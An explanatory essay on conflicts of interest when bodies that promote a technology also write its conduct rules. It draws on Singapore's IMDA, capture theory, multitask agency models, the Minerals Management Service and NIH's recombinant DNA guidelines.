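# Conflicts of interest when technology promotion bodies also write the ethics rules

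## What dual-role bodies are and how to judge the rules they write

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency responsible for telecommunications, broadcasting, film and the digital economy. Parliament set it up in 2016 by merging the country's media regulator with parts of its information technology agency, and gave it fourteen functions, which are reproduced in the notes to the accounts in IMDA's *Independent Auditors’ Report* for the year to March 2020. The first is to promote the "efficiency, competitiveness (including internationally) and development" of Singapore's technology and media industry. Later functions are to regulate the same industry, including by approving telephone prices and keeping programmes within "good taste or decency". One function combines promotion and regulation, requiring IMDA to encourage Singaporeans to go online and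 trade there, and "to establish regulatory frameworks for that purpose". Taken literally, this means the frameworks are meant to increase internet use.

IMDA regulates and promotes the same industries by design. In *Opening Speech by SMS Tan Kiat How for the Second Reading* of a bill to amend IMDA's founding Act, Tan (2026), a senior minister of state, described the agency to Parliament as the "single regulator and industry developer" for telecommunications and media. He explained that by 2016 the making, carrying and viewing of content were converging, so one body should handle them all.

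A dual-role body promotes a technology or industry and also writes or applies conduct rules for it. Its promotion duty, which may come from a law, a charter or its members, is to increase the use of, investment in or competitiveness of that technology or industry. Conduct rules are the principles, codes, guidelines or standards for how developers and users of the technology should behave. IMDA's annual report, *Architecting Singapore’s Digital Future* (2025), covers both roles. The chairman counts it as progress that the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% to 14.5% in a year, and a few chapters later the agency sets out its AI governance framework.

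### Agencies, platforms and associations

IMDA is an example of a government agency with two duties. A public-private platform brings officials and companies into one organisation, which promotes a technology and helps to draft guidance on its use. IMDA works through one, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's membership tripled in a year to 200 companies, and it took part in a 2025 pilot of AI testing that contributed to a guide for businesses. An industry association belongs to its member firms. The American Chemistry Council, for example, lobbies for US chemical makers and also runs Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that its members must adopt. A few private bodies are self-regulatory organisations (SROs), which are funded by an industry, write and enforce rules for it, and usually answer to a government supervisor.

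The types differ most in what an unhappy company can do. A firm that dislikes a platform's guidance can resign, and an association that disciplines its largest members may lose their fees. A company can escape IMDA's jurisdiction only by leaving the Singapore market. For that reason alone, one would expect a state agency to write firmer rules than a trade body, even if both were equally keen for the industry to grow.

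In practice the types overlap. IMDA's functions, as quoted in Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*, include "to promote, where suitable, self‑regulation". The amending bill that Tan introduced goes further, allowing IMDA to approve documents prepared by other organisations, including industry associations, as codes for the media sector and to require compliance with them. Parliament passed the bill on 7 May 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill to amend IMDA Act passed to strengthen competition and consumer protection* (2026). Tan argued that the change avoids duplicate rule-making and that companies accept rules more readily when their own industry wrote them. It also means that a regulator can enforce a text first written by a body whose members pay it to look after their interests.

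### Conflict of interest, personal gain and capture

An institutional conflict of interest is a clash between two duties of the same organisation, and it exists even if no one gains financially. The board that IMDA lists in its annual report includes the managing partner of a venture capital firm. If, hypothetically, the board had to decide on a rule affecting a company in that partner's fund, the partner would have a personal conflict, which could be resolved in the ordinary way by declaring the stake and withdrawing from the decision. Withdrawing would not resolve the institutional conflict, because the first duty on IMDA's statutory list binds every officer, including those who own no shares. One of the agency's deputy chief executives has both duties in a single job, under the title "Connectivity Development & Regulation". The remedy for an institutional conflict is to separate promotion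 from rule-making, by placing them in different organisations or at least in divisions with their own budgets, staff and leadership.

International advice on regulators does not settle how seriously to take such a conflict. OECD's *Governance of regulators* cites the organisation's 2012 recommendation that regulators should decide on an "objective, impartial and consistent basis, without conflict of interest". A personal stake clearly breaches that standard. It is less clear whether conflicting duties that a parliament deliberately wrote into law also breach it, because an officer who trades some safety for some growth is doing what the law requires.

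Regulatory capture is a different problem, in which a regulator persistently serves the regulated industry's interest at the public's expense. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add the strict condition that the shift away from the public interest must come about "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They admit that this condition will miss some real cases, but they accept that because they think people diagnose capture far too often.

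Under Carpenter and Moss's test, a dual-role agency is not captured if it softens a code because its statute obliges it to help the industry grow and no company asked for the change. The public still ends up with the same soft code as it would under capture. Capture and the promotion duty can also reinforce each other, because a lobbyist seeking leniency from a dual-role body can point to that duty, whereas one lobbying an ordinary safety regulator has to argue that leniency is safe.

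Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but leaves a net benefit. The same distinction is useful for judging codes written by bodies with a duty to promote a technology. Such a code may be weaker than one an independent regulator would have written and still leave people better off than no code.

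### Soft law

Most of the rules at issue are soft law, meaning conduct rules that no court or agency can enforce directly. The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) is an intergovernmental body that works to expand its members' digital economies. Its principles for ethical AI contrast "prescriptive regulatory frameworks", which carry explicit prohibitions and consequences, with "soft-governance models", which rely on guidelines and self-regulation (DCO, 2025).

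New technologies often get voluntary rules first, and some of the reasons have nothing to do with favouring industry. Voluntary rules are quicker to change. Tan told Parliament that if IMDA's existing media code did not already forbid an unfair practice, IMDA could not stop it without first revising and reissuing the code, and that consumers would be worse off in the meantime. A statute takes longer still, whereas DCO can amend its principles without notice. Early on, companies also hold most of the information about what goes wrong, and they share it more freely when an admission cannot lead to a fine. An agency with no legal power over AI can still publish a guide to it. And where governments differ widely, a voluntary text may be the only one they will all sign. The "responsible AI" roadmap for 2025 to 2030 from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, was written under a US aid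 contract and concludes from talks with experts that top-down rules seldom deliver results in the region.

Soft law also suits a body that wants investment, which gives reason for suspicion. The ASEAN roadmap's action areas for responsible AI include both faster adoption of AI by businesses of every size and the use of tools to reduce its risks. The roadmap itself observes that responsible-AI initiatives in the region tend to get lower priority than policies that attract venture capital.

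Voluntary rules can later gain legal weight. A government can make compliance a condition of its contracts, a court can treat a guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and an agency can adopt a voluntary standard as a binding code, as IMDA may now do for media. The label "voluntary" is therefore a poor guide to a document's eventual effect, and the text itself needs inspecting.

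### Five tests of rigour

Readers can use five tests of rigour to compare rules across technologies and countries. A rule is rigorous to the extent that it is specific, covers the risky cases, can be checked independently, is backed by a penalty, and is tightened after a failure.

A rule is specific if two strangers given the same facts would agree on whether a company had complied. Its coverage depends on who and what it leaves out. A code for AI that binds small app makers but omits frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, misses much of the danger. Exemptions can have the same effect. A regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets selected firms test products under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time, may exempt precisely the untried products from the ordinary rules.

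Checking is independent when the company does not control the checker. Singapore's online safety code requires large social media services to file annual reports, and IMDA published its own assessment of the services in February 2025. It found them weaker on protecting children and handling users' complaints than on general safety measures. IMDA is separate from the platforms it assessed, but this test does not settle whether a checker with a duty to promote the industry has too great a stake in the industry's success.

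A penalty can be a fine, a ban, or the loss of something the company values. The last test concerns a body's history rather than the text of its rules, and IMDA is a good example of a dual-role body that passes it. Some telecommunications providers were changing the price or terms of subscriptions mid-contract. Tan recounted that IMDA prohibited the practice by a direction in 2015 and later wrote the ban into its code.

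Two invented clauses on bias in AI systems show how the tests work.

| Test | "Developers should strive for fairness" | "Developers must publish error rates by group each year, checked by an outside auditor, or lose certification" |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | No: any developer can claim to strive | Largely: there is a figure and a deadline, though "group" and "error" need definitions |
| Covers the risky cases | All developers in name, with nothing definite to apply to them | Only developers that hold certification |
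| Independently checked | No | Yes, provided the auditor can afford to displease the client |
| Backed by a penalty | No | Yes, if customers or the law insist on certification |
| Tightened after failure | The wording cannot show it | The wording cannot show it |

The stricter clause is much better, but it has gaps. If certification is optional, the developers with the worst systems can avoid it. The clause also sets no limit on errors, so a company could publish very high error rates every year, pay its auditor and still comply. The vague clause applies more widely, which is typical, because it is easy to include everybody in a rule that requires nothing of them.

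Real clauses tend to fall in between. DCO introduces its principles as "not intended to be restrictive", yet its passage on fairness lists the protected attributes, distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and calls for regular audits and for changes to a system when bias appears. This is much more specific than "strive for fairness", but it names no auditor, threshold or sanction.

The five tests measure rigour, but a rule could pass them all and still do harm, for example by keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss describe work by the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas, who claimed that US workplace safety and environmental regulation burdened small firms more than their larger rivals.

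### Why a weak rule proves little by itself

If a dual-role body publishes a code that fails four of the five tests, its promotion duty may be to blame. But perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure the harm, so the drafters had nothing specific to write. Or perhaps the legislature gave the agency no power to issue fines or send in auditors, in which case a body devoted wholly to safety would have produced much the same document.

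The weak code is almost no evidence that promotion duties weaken rules. Suppose 90% of early codes for new technologies would be vague if promotion duties had no effect, and 95% would be if those duties weakened rules. Someone who started at even odds and then read one vague code from a dual-role body should think it about 51% likely that promotion duties weaken rules.

Carpenter and Moss make the same complaint about research on capture. Their example is a US standard limiting cotton dust in mills. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes once they had met the standard, and inferred that they now valued it as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can remain unchanged through inertia, because American institutions make any change hard, or because the public likes it. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a contestable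 account of what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused part of that shift. The third requirement changes for a dual-role body, because the suspected cause is the body's own duty to promote the technology. The first two still apply, and the five tests can serve as an imperfect account of the public interest.

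More useful evidence comes from comparing similar bodies with and without a promotion duty, or one body before and after its duties change. The strongest design does both. For example, an agency's rules might pass two tests on average while it has both duties and four after it loses the promotion duty. Over the same years, the rules of a similar agency abroad that kept both duties might go from passing two tests to passing three. One of the first agency's two additional passes then probably came from better knowledge of the technology or a change in politics, and only the other can be credited to the reform.

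Even that design can give misleading results. Legislatures give agencies promotion duties when a technology is young and promising, when rules are also limited for other reasons, so comparisons across agencies will tend to make the duty look worse than it is. Reformers usually remove the duty after a scandal or a long public dispute, when voters want stricter rules from whoever is in charge. Any interpretation of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress broke up in 1974, has to account for this.

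Rules that one agency wrote around the same time can also be compared. IMDA's online safety code requires large platforms to report every year, while its AI framework is voluntary. IMDA had the same duty to promote industry when it wrote both, so that duty alone cannot explain how rigorous its rules are. It may still explain part of the difference, because Singapore is trying hard to become an AI hub and has less to gain from being lenient with a few established social media companies.

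An organisation's internal documents can help when there are no more comparisons to make, if people don't read too much into them. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, since it would incline to "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only what one interested lawyer expected to happen. Successive drafts of a code are better evidence than such a letter, especially if the dates and comments show who asked for a penalty to be removed and what reason they gave.

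## How two duties compete for an agency's effort

An agency with a promotion duty can neglect safeguards even if no company lobbies it and all its staff are honest. Staff have limited hours, and their overseers can see the results of some work much better than others. Economists first modelled this problem in private firms, and legal scholars later applied the model to government.

### Effort follows what overseers can measure

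Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. One of their examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well but hardly measure curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher paid this way has a reason to spend more time on basic skills and less on the others.

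The best bonus depends on how much the measured work displaces other work. If the tests are accurate, it is B₁ − d × B₂, where B₁ is the value to the school of a little more basic teaching, B₂ is the value of a little more higher-order teaching, and d is the amount of higher-order teaching that a teacher drops for each extra unit of basic teaching. If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and d is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If the two kinds support each other, d is negative and the bonus should exceed 1. If every hour spent on one comes out of the other, d is 1 and a flat salary is best, however accurate the tests are. Noisy tests and teachers who dislike risk reduce the bonus further. A flat salary works only under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the employer asks.

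A minister or legislature overseeing an agency rewards or punishes it through budgets, praise and hostile hearings rather than bonuses. Promotion produces figures that can inform those decisions, such as the share of small firms using AI that IMDA's chairman reports. Safeguards mostly prevent accidents, and nobody can count the accidents that did not happen. Some safeguard work is easy to see, such as publishing a code, but it is much harder to see whether the agency then checked that companies followed it. The model suggests that dual-role bodies would publish rules readily but limit independent checking.

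Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider how an employer should divide tasks between two identical workers when either could do any of them. They find that one worker should get the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong rewards, and the other should get the tasks that are hardest to measure. This is the economic argument for separating an agency's two duties. They add that an employer cannot always separate tasks, since one person usually decides both how fast and how well to do a piece of work.

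### A worked example

Suppose an agency divides its effort between promotion, p, and safeguards, s. A unit of either is worth 0.6 to the public. Ministers see all of the promotion work but only two thirds of the safeguard work, so the agency earns credit of 0.6 for a unit of promotion and 0.4 for a unit of safeguards. Both tasks use the same staff, and each extra hour costs them more than the one before. The agency chooses p and s to maximise

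0.6p + 0.4s − (p + s)²/2

An extra unit of effort costs p + s on either task, but it always earns more credit when spent on promotion. The agency therefore does no safeguard work and increases promotion until the extra cost equals the extra credit, at p = 0.6 and s = 0. A separate agency responsible only for safeguards would maximise 0.4s − s²/2 and choose s = 0.4.

This outcome is more extreme than real life. The joint agency in the example would do no safeguard work even if ministers could see 99% of it, whereas real agencies have staff with professional pride and laws that set minimum duties. If the law required s = 0.2, the agency would comply and cut promotion to 0.4, because its total effort would stay at 0.6. The comparison also makes the split look better than it is, because the two separate agencies supply 1.0 units of effort between them against the joint agency's 0.6, and taxpayers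 have to fund the second workforce.

Now suppose the two tasks help each other. Engineers who visit companies to promote a technology learn where it goes wrong, and that knowledge improves the safety rules. Suppose also that the tasks no longer tire the same people. The agency's payoff becomes

0.6p + 0.4s − (p² + s²)/2 + 0.5ps

where the last term is the benefit of shared expertise. The best level of promotion is now p = 0.6 + 0.5s, and the best level of safeguards is s = 0.4 + 0.5p. Solving the two equations together gives p of about 1.07 and s of about 0.93. If a legislature splits this agency and the two halves lose the shared expertise, they choose 0.6 and 0.4, and the public gets less of both.

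Both payoffs follow the formula 0.6p + 0.4s − (p² + s²)/2 + h × ps, where h measures how much the tasks help or hinder each other. In the original example, h = −1, and in the one with shared expertise, h = 0.5.

| h | Joint agency: promotion | Joint agency: safeguards | Two agencies: promotion | Two agencies: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (full competition for staff) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
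| −0.3 (mild competition) | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 (no interaction) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 (shared expertise) | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The joint agency does more safeguard work than the separate one when h is above zero, and less when h is below zero. The model can therefore support either design, depending on the sign of h.

Competition for staff lowers h, as do strict rules that slow the spread of the technology, while shared knowledge raises it. A reassuring code may win as much trust as a rigorous one, at least until something goes wrong. This weakens agencies' common argument that h is higher still because people adopt a technology more readily when they trust it. The benefit of keeping both duties in one agency may also be smaller than the table suggests, since separate agencies can still exchange data and staff.

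### Making one agency do both jobs

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to US administrative law. He argues that agencies will systematically underperform on a hard-to-measure goal when it conflicts with one that is easier to measure, even if they want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured them. Biber admits that the model fits government loosely. Congress cannot adjust an agency's rewards as finely as a firm adjusts pay, and hearings and budget fights take up time that legislators meant to save by delegating.

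An agency could in principle solve the problem itself by learning to measure the neglected goal. Biber doubts that many will, because agencies recruit people who believe in the main mission and because staff tend to keep doing what they have always done. His main case is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber and protect forests. For decades it set aside areas where no one could log commercially. As timber became more valuable, the service increasingly reopened such areas to logging.

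Congress responded in 1964 with the Wilderness Act, which lets only Congress create or abolish a wilderness area. That removed the agency's temptation, but Congress has since had to pass dozens of statutes to run the system, and it could not take over every decision that agencies make.

Splitting the agency is the remedy economists and political scientists recommend most often, and Congress has used it several times. Biber thinks the remedy's role is "likely quite limited". Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need a coordinator, which would then have all the conflicting goals. This problem is less obvious for a technology than for a forest, because two agencies can regulate and promote the same software without physically getting in each other's way, though they may still need the same scarce experts.

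A legislature can also change who works in the agency. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full studies and 50,000 shorter ones a year. Biber thinks the Act's most important effect may have been on recruitment. The Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers needed biologists and other specialists to write the studies, and the new staff cared about goals that foresters and engineers had treated as secondary. In the terms of the worked example, these agencies acquired people who would do safeguard work even without credit for it.

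Another approach is to have agencies take part in each other's decisions so that certain goals aren't overlooked, as *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (DeShazo and Freeman, 2005) describes. According to Biber, the lobbying agency's comments have little or no legal force. They work by persuasion, by alerting politicians, and by pushing the other agency to measure what it has neglected. A stronger version lets one agency block another, as when the White House budget office reviews regulations for their economic costs. Blocking powers produce firmer compliance but also more delay and litigation.

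The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must weigh electricity against the health of rivers when it licenses a hydroelectric dam, and fish and wildlife agencies send it recommendations. *Testing theories of agency behavior* (2001) analysed how FERC treated 933 of these recommendations, covering 72 dams that it relicensed between 1980 and 1996. It found that a new statute, the Electric Consumers Protection Act, substantially altered FERC's decisions, while the arrival of the Clinton administration had a mixed effect. Kosnik, in *Balancing Environmental Protection and Energy Production in the Federal Hydropower Licensing Process*, looked at nearly 500 licences issued from 1983 to 2005 and found that legal and institutional constraints were by far the largest influence. Both results suggest that a legislature can shift the balance inside a single agency by changing its legal duties.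 Neither study compares FERC with a regulator that has only one of the two goals, so they cannot show whether giving the goals to separate agencies would have protected rivers better.

### Carrigan's test on 144 US agencies

In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) looked for the effect of combined duties across the US federal government. He used ratings from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the White House Office of Management and Budget ran from 2002 to 2008. Examiners from the budget office worked with each agency to grade its programmes on purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which recorded how far a programme had met its goals on a scale from 0 to 100. He combined the grades of 1,062 programmes into a score for each of 144 agencies, giving larger programmes more weight.

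He called an agency a multiple-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one non-regulatory programme. He also used a survey of federal employees to see how many strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals.

| Type of agency | Number | Average results score | Staff who strongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
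| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Combines regulation with other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored about 9 points below the other agencies as a group. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and about the same when he compared agencies within the same government department. He estimates that this is roughly a 20% difference in measured performance.

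The combined agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, scoring 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. This suggests that they were not sacrificing regulation to their other duties, since they should then have done well at those duties. Agencies that spent more of their budget on regulation scored no differently from those that spent less. Mixing tasks was not always harmful. For example, agencies that combined research programmes with other work scored no worse than those that did not.

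One possible explanation for the gap is that staff with several missions are less clear about their agency's goals. The survey supports this only partly. Controlling for how clearly staff understood those goals shrank the gap by about 14%, but when Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, clarity explained none of it.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the ratings. Officials of a Republican White House awarded them, and agencies with a conservative reputation scored much better. An agency about as conservative as the Department of the Interior scored 11 points higher than one about as liberal as the Department of Labor, a larger difference than the penalty for combining duties. Carrigan adjusts for this, but only with a scale built from expert opinion. The budget office might also have set combined agencies harder goals, though he thinks that unlikely because examiners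 graded each programme separately. Because the office re-graded only some programmes each year, he could not compare an agency before and after a change in its duties, which would have been much stronger evidence.

Two further limits matter more for dual-role bodies. Carrigan's category includes regulators with any other programme, so one that also hands out research grants counts the same as one charged with expanding its industry. The ratings measure whether an agency met its own goals, so a regulator with weak rules and modest targets could score 90. Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem concerns work that overseers fail to measure, which a grade built on measured goals will mostly miss. The equal scores for regulation and other work therefore count against the idea of visible sacrifice, but provide little evidence about neglect that no one recorded.

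### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's case study is of the Minerals Management Service, the agency that critics of combined duties cite most often. Part of the US Department of the Interior, it sold leases for offshore oil drilling, regulated the drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven men. About 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped, compared with roughly 250,000 from the tanker Exxon Valdez in 1989. Carrigan uses this comparison in *Reform in Real Time* to explain why the public reacted so strongly.

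A month after the explosion, Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, announced that he would break up the agency because its three missions conflicted. A new revenue office opened in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest of the agency between a Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, for leasing and development, and a Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement.

The case against the old structure seemed strong. Stricter regulation would have reduced drilling and therefore revenue, part of which the agency could use to cover its own budget. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that some staff accepted meals, trips and golf outings from oil companies, and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts. A second report, in May 2010, described gifts to staff in a Louisiana office that oversaw offshore operations. Some agency scientists also complained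 that lease decisions gave too little weight to the environmental risks they had found.

Carrigan explains that the duties were combined because separating them had worked badly. Before 1982 the Geological Survey collected oil revenue and supervised leases, while the Bureau of Land Management ran offshore lease sales. The Survey was a scientific body and collected revenue poorly. An independent commission estimated that the government was losing several hundred million dollars a year, partly because companies took oil without reporting it. A congressional committee blamed the divided arrangement for "neglect, duplication, and turf wars". Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service to combine the duties, and the move had wide support.

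The new agency kept its revenue collectors apart from its offshore regulators. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports Carrigan's argument that most of the worst misconduct took place in the revenue unit, which was separate from the regulatory offices in both location and function. An official who accepted a golf trip while selling government oil did not weaken a drilling rule by doing so. Carrigan attributes the agency's chronic trouble with revenue to the separation itself, which made it hard to coordinate work that needed both divisions.

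The separation was less complete than this suggests. The Louisiana office did regulate drilling, and its inspectors had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected and had worked for oil companies on the same platforms. One regional supervisor allegedly accepted hunting and fishing trips from a drilling company and then wrote a letter supporting its $90 million insurance claim. But the gifts in that office stopped in 2007, three years before the spill, so they are at most indirect evidence about the regulation of BP's well.

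Carrigan also points out that for years Congress questioned the agency mainly about revenue and rarely about regulation. He reasons that if revenue work had been undermining safety, congressional oversight would probably have revealed it. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, however, the lack of questions about safety might be a sign that revenue work was undermining it. Revenue is measured in dollars and easy to check, so overseers ask about it, and an agency that keeps getting questions about revenue will focus on revenue.

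Carrigan's doubts apply mainly to tax collection. He is much less reassuring about offshore oil development, the duty closest to promotion. Watt had put development and regulation in a single division, again to end delays between agencies. Carrigan accepts that this "paved the way" for the service to favour drilling over safety and the environment. He attributes the choice to voters and politicians who wanted more domestic oil, and says the agency followed their wishes.

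This leaves open what a separate safety regulator would have done under the same political pressure. If Congress and the public wanted oil, they could have underfunded it or appointed a lenient director. But it would have had no development targets, and its staff could have objected to a lease without holding back another part of their own division. Carrigan does not claim that conflicting goals played no part in the disaster.

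Other accounts treat the regulator as a secondary cause. Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (2017) treats the industry's dealings with a weak regulator as a factor in the spill. It also cites the national commission that investigated, which called a failure of industry management the "clear root cause". A better regulator might have caught the companies' mistakes, but the agency's structure was at least two causal steps removed from the explosion.

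### Capture, and what structure can change

After the spill, many commentators called the service a captured agency. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book on capture, Moss and Carpenter use Carrigan's study to illustrate how capture can be diagnosed too quickly. They accept that industry influenced the service, but stress that voters and elected politicians also pushed it towards the industry and gave it aims that were hard to reconcile. Their agreement with Carrigan is not an independent check, because his study appears in the same book and Carpenter supervised the dissertation it came from.

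Moss and Carpenter also draw on other cases, including the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to open more frequencies to broadcasters. Historians took this as a favour to the existing stations, but Moss and a co-author found no evidence that the stations had lobbied improperly for it. Every major group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision. Moss and Carpenter conclude that neither an agency's design nor an outcome that pleases industry is enough to prove capture. Regulators of complicated industries depend on companies for information, and some decisions will look favourable to those companies even when no better option is available for the public.

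Moss and Carpenter also express the distinction between weak and strong capture in arithmetic. Let B be the benefit of a regulation, K its cost and C the loss from industry influence. If B is 10 and K is 6, capture is weak while C is below 4, and the sensible response is to reduce the influence. Above 4, capture is strong, and the government should fix or abolish the regulation. For a promotion duty, C would be the loss from softer rules. A full calculation would also add the benefit of expertise shared between the two duties, which Moss and Carpenter have no reason to include because capture has no such benefit.

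Shared expertise is a central theme of *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how regulators are organised. Regulators with several missions can share information and avoid doing the same work twice, but they tend to have less clear goals and can find it harder to manage and motivate staff. Separating the missions within a regulator makes its goals clearer but makes sharing harder. Carrigan and Poole found no arrangement without such drawbacks.

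They also found that legal structure determines less than reformers expect. Much depends on whether divisions share a building and systems, and whether staff come from one profession or several. Managers control most of these things even when a legislature controls the rest. Similarly, the law only partly secures a regulator's independence from ministers. It may protect the regulator's head from dismissal, but the regulator will remain sensitive to the politicians who set its budget. Funding it through industry fees removes that pressure. Some fear that this invites capture instead, but Carrigan and Poole found little evidence either way.

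Carrigan's later book, also called *Structured to Fail?*, keeps the finding that combined regulators perform worse on average, but argues that combining can still be the better choice for a particular agency. The choice depends on how closely the tasks are linked, whether the agency can organise itself to contain the conflict, what politicians and the public want, and how the industry is changing. IMDA combines its duties more closely than the Minerals Management Service did with revenue, since one of its deputy chief executives is responsible for both developing and regulating connectivity. That official can easily apply what the developers learn to the rules. But if the two duties conflict, the division may compromise before anyone outside it hears of the disagreement.

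## When the promoter drafts the safety rules: biotechnology

When an agency compromises between its duties, successive drafts of its rules can show where. A duty to promote a technology could affect the choice of questions a rule will answer, the first draft, the comments on it, or the final approval. Biotechnology has good records of these steps, beginning with the US rules on recombinant DNA. That technique, which scientists first reported in 1972, takes a gene from one species and inserts it into the cells of another.

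### How NIH wrote its guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main US government funder of medical research, and in the mid-1970s it paid for most American work on recombinant DNA. The researchers themselves asked for rules. At a 1973 conference, biologists worried that a harmless laboratory bacterium might become infectious after receiving foreign genes. In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel under the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, asked NIH to form a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international conference, which met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

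The scientists had in effect chosen their own funder to write the rules. Erwin Chargaff, another prominent biochemist, considered this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Others, including James Watson and David Baltimore, urged NIH to go ahead so that laboratories across the country would follow one predictable standard.

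NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met the day after Asilomar. All of its original members were scientists, and its job was to say how researchers could do the experiments safely. *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), noted that nobody had asked RAC whether the research should go ahead at all. Critics complained that one early draft of its safety rules was "tailored to fit particular experiments that are already on the drawing boards". But only a few members worked with recombinant DNA, and OTA was more troubled that the committee had no experts on epidemiology, infectious disease or occupational health.

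The text that RAC adopted in December 1975 banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Talbot's account from inside NIH, describes these levels. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to survive an escape.

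RAC's chairman telephoned NIH's new director, Donald Fredrickson, to say that the rules were ready. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the chairman returned to the committee with his shoulders drooping and reported that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing. Many of the scientists resented this, since NIH had no legal obligation to consult the public about conditions on its own grants. After the February 1976 hearing, NIH changed some of the "shoulds" to "shalls" and added administrative requirements, which made the final version somewhat firmer than the committee's draft. Fredrickson, who had insisted on the hearing and who headed the agency that promoted the research, issued the guidelines that June.

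### Who had to obey

The guidelines were not law, but NIH could enforce them by suspending or ending its funding, either for one offending project or for every project at a university. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to apply the rules to all its work with the technique, whoever paid for it. Other federal agencies soon adopted the same rules for the research they funded. The possible penalty was severe, but NIH enforced the rules gently. By 1981 there had been three known violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health. In the first two, NIH accepted that the researchers had misunderstood the rules, and it was still investigating the third.

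Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, although most followed them. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to close this gap. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, by Talbot's count, and none reached the floor of either house.

NIH took a side in the debate over legislation. Fredrickson preferred guidelines because they were easier to revise and scientists found them more acceptable. He recounts that in February 1977 leading scientists came to NIH at its invitation to read selected passages of a proposed law, including its heavy penalties. Scientists and their organisations soon appealed to Congress, and over the next two years legislators lost interest. NIH's duty to promote research may have had its largest effect here, by helping to keep the rules voluntary for industry. The evidence is only suggestive, because Congress was deeply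 divided anyway.

RAC wanted stricter rules than the government did. In May 1979 its members voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the secretary of the department that oversaw NIH, decided to continue with a voluntary scheme, which NIH added to the guidelines in January 1980.

Under this scheme, companies could submit their plans to RAC, which discussed trade secrets in closed session. Some members disliked the secrecy and stayed away. After approval, a company's own biosafety committee decided whether its plant met the standard, and NIH could not penalize a company whose plant fell short. Patricia King, a lawyer on RAC, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee was approving projects it had no authority over. RAC also had no expert in industrial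 fermentation until January 1981, although it began reviewing industrial applications in September 1979.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but there was so little checking that few violations would have come to light anyway. The office thought that NIH, as a promoter of research, "cannot be expected to act aggressively to fill this regulatory void".

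### Public members and the conflict that remained

RAC gained a professor of government and a bioethicist in 1976. In December 1978, Califano's department made a larger change, expanding RAC to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or occupational health. The secretary took over the appointment of members from the director of NIH. Fredrickson had doubts about lay members but later supported the change because it reduced the political tension. Local biosafety committees also had to include at least two people from outside the institution.

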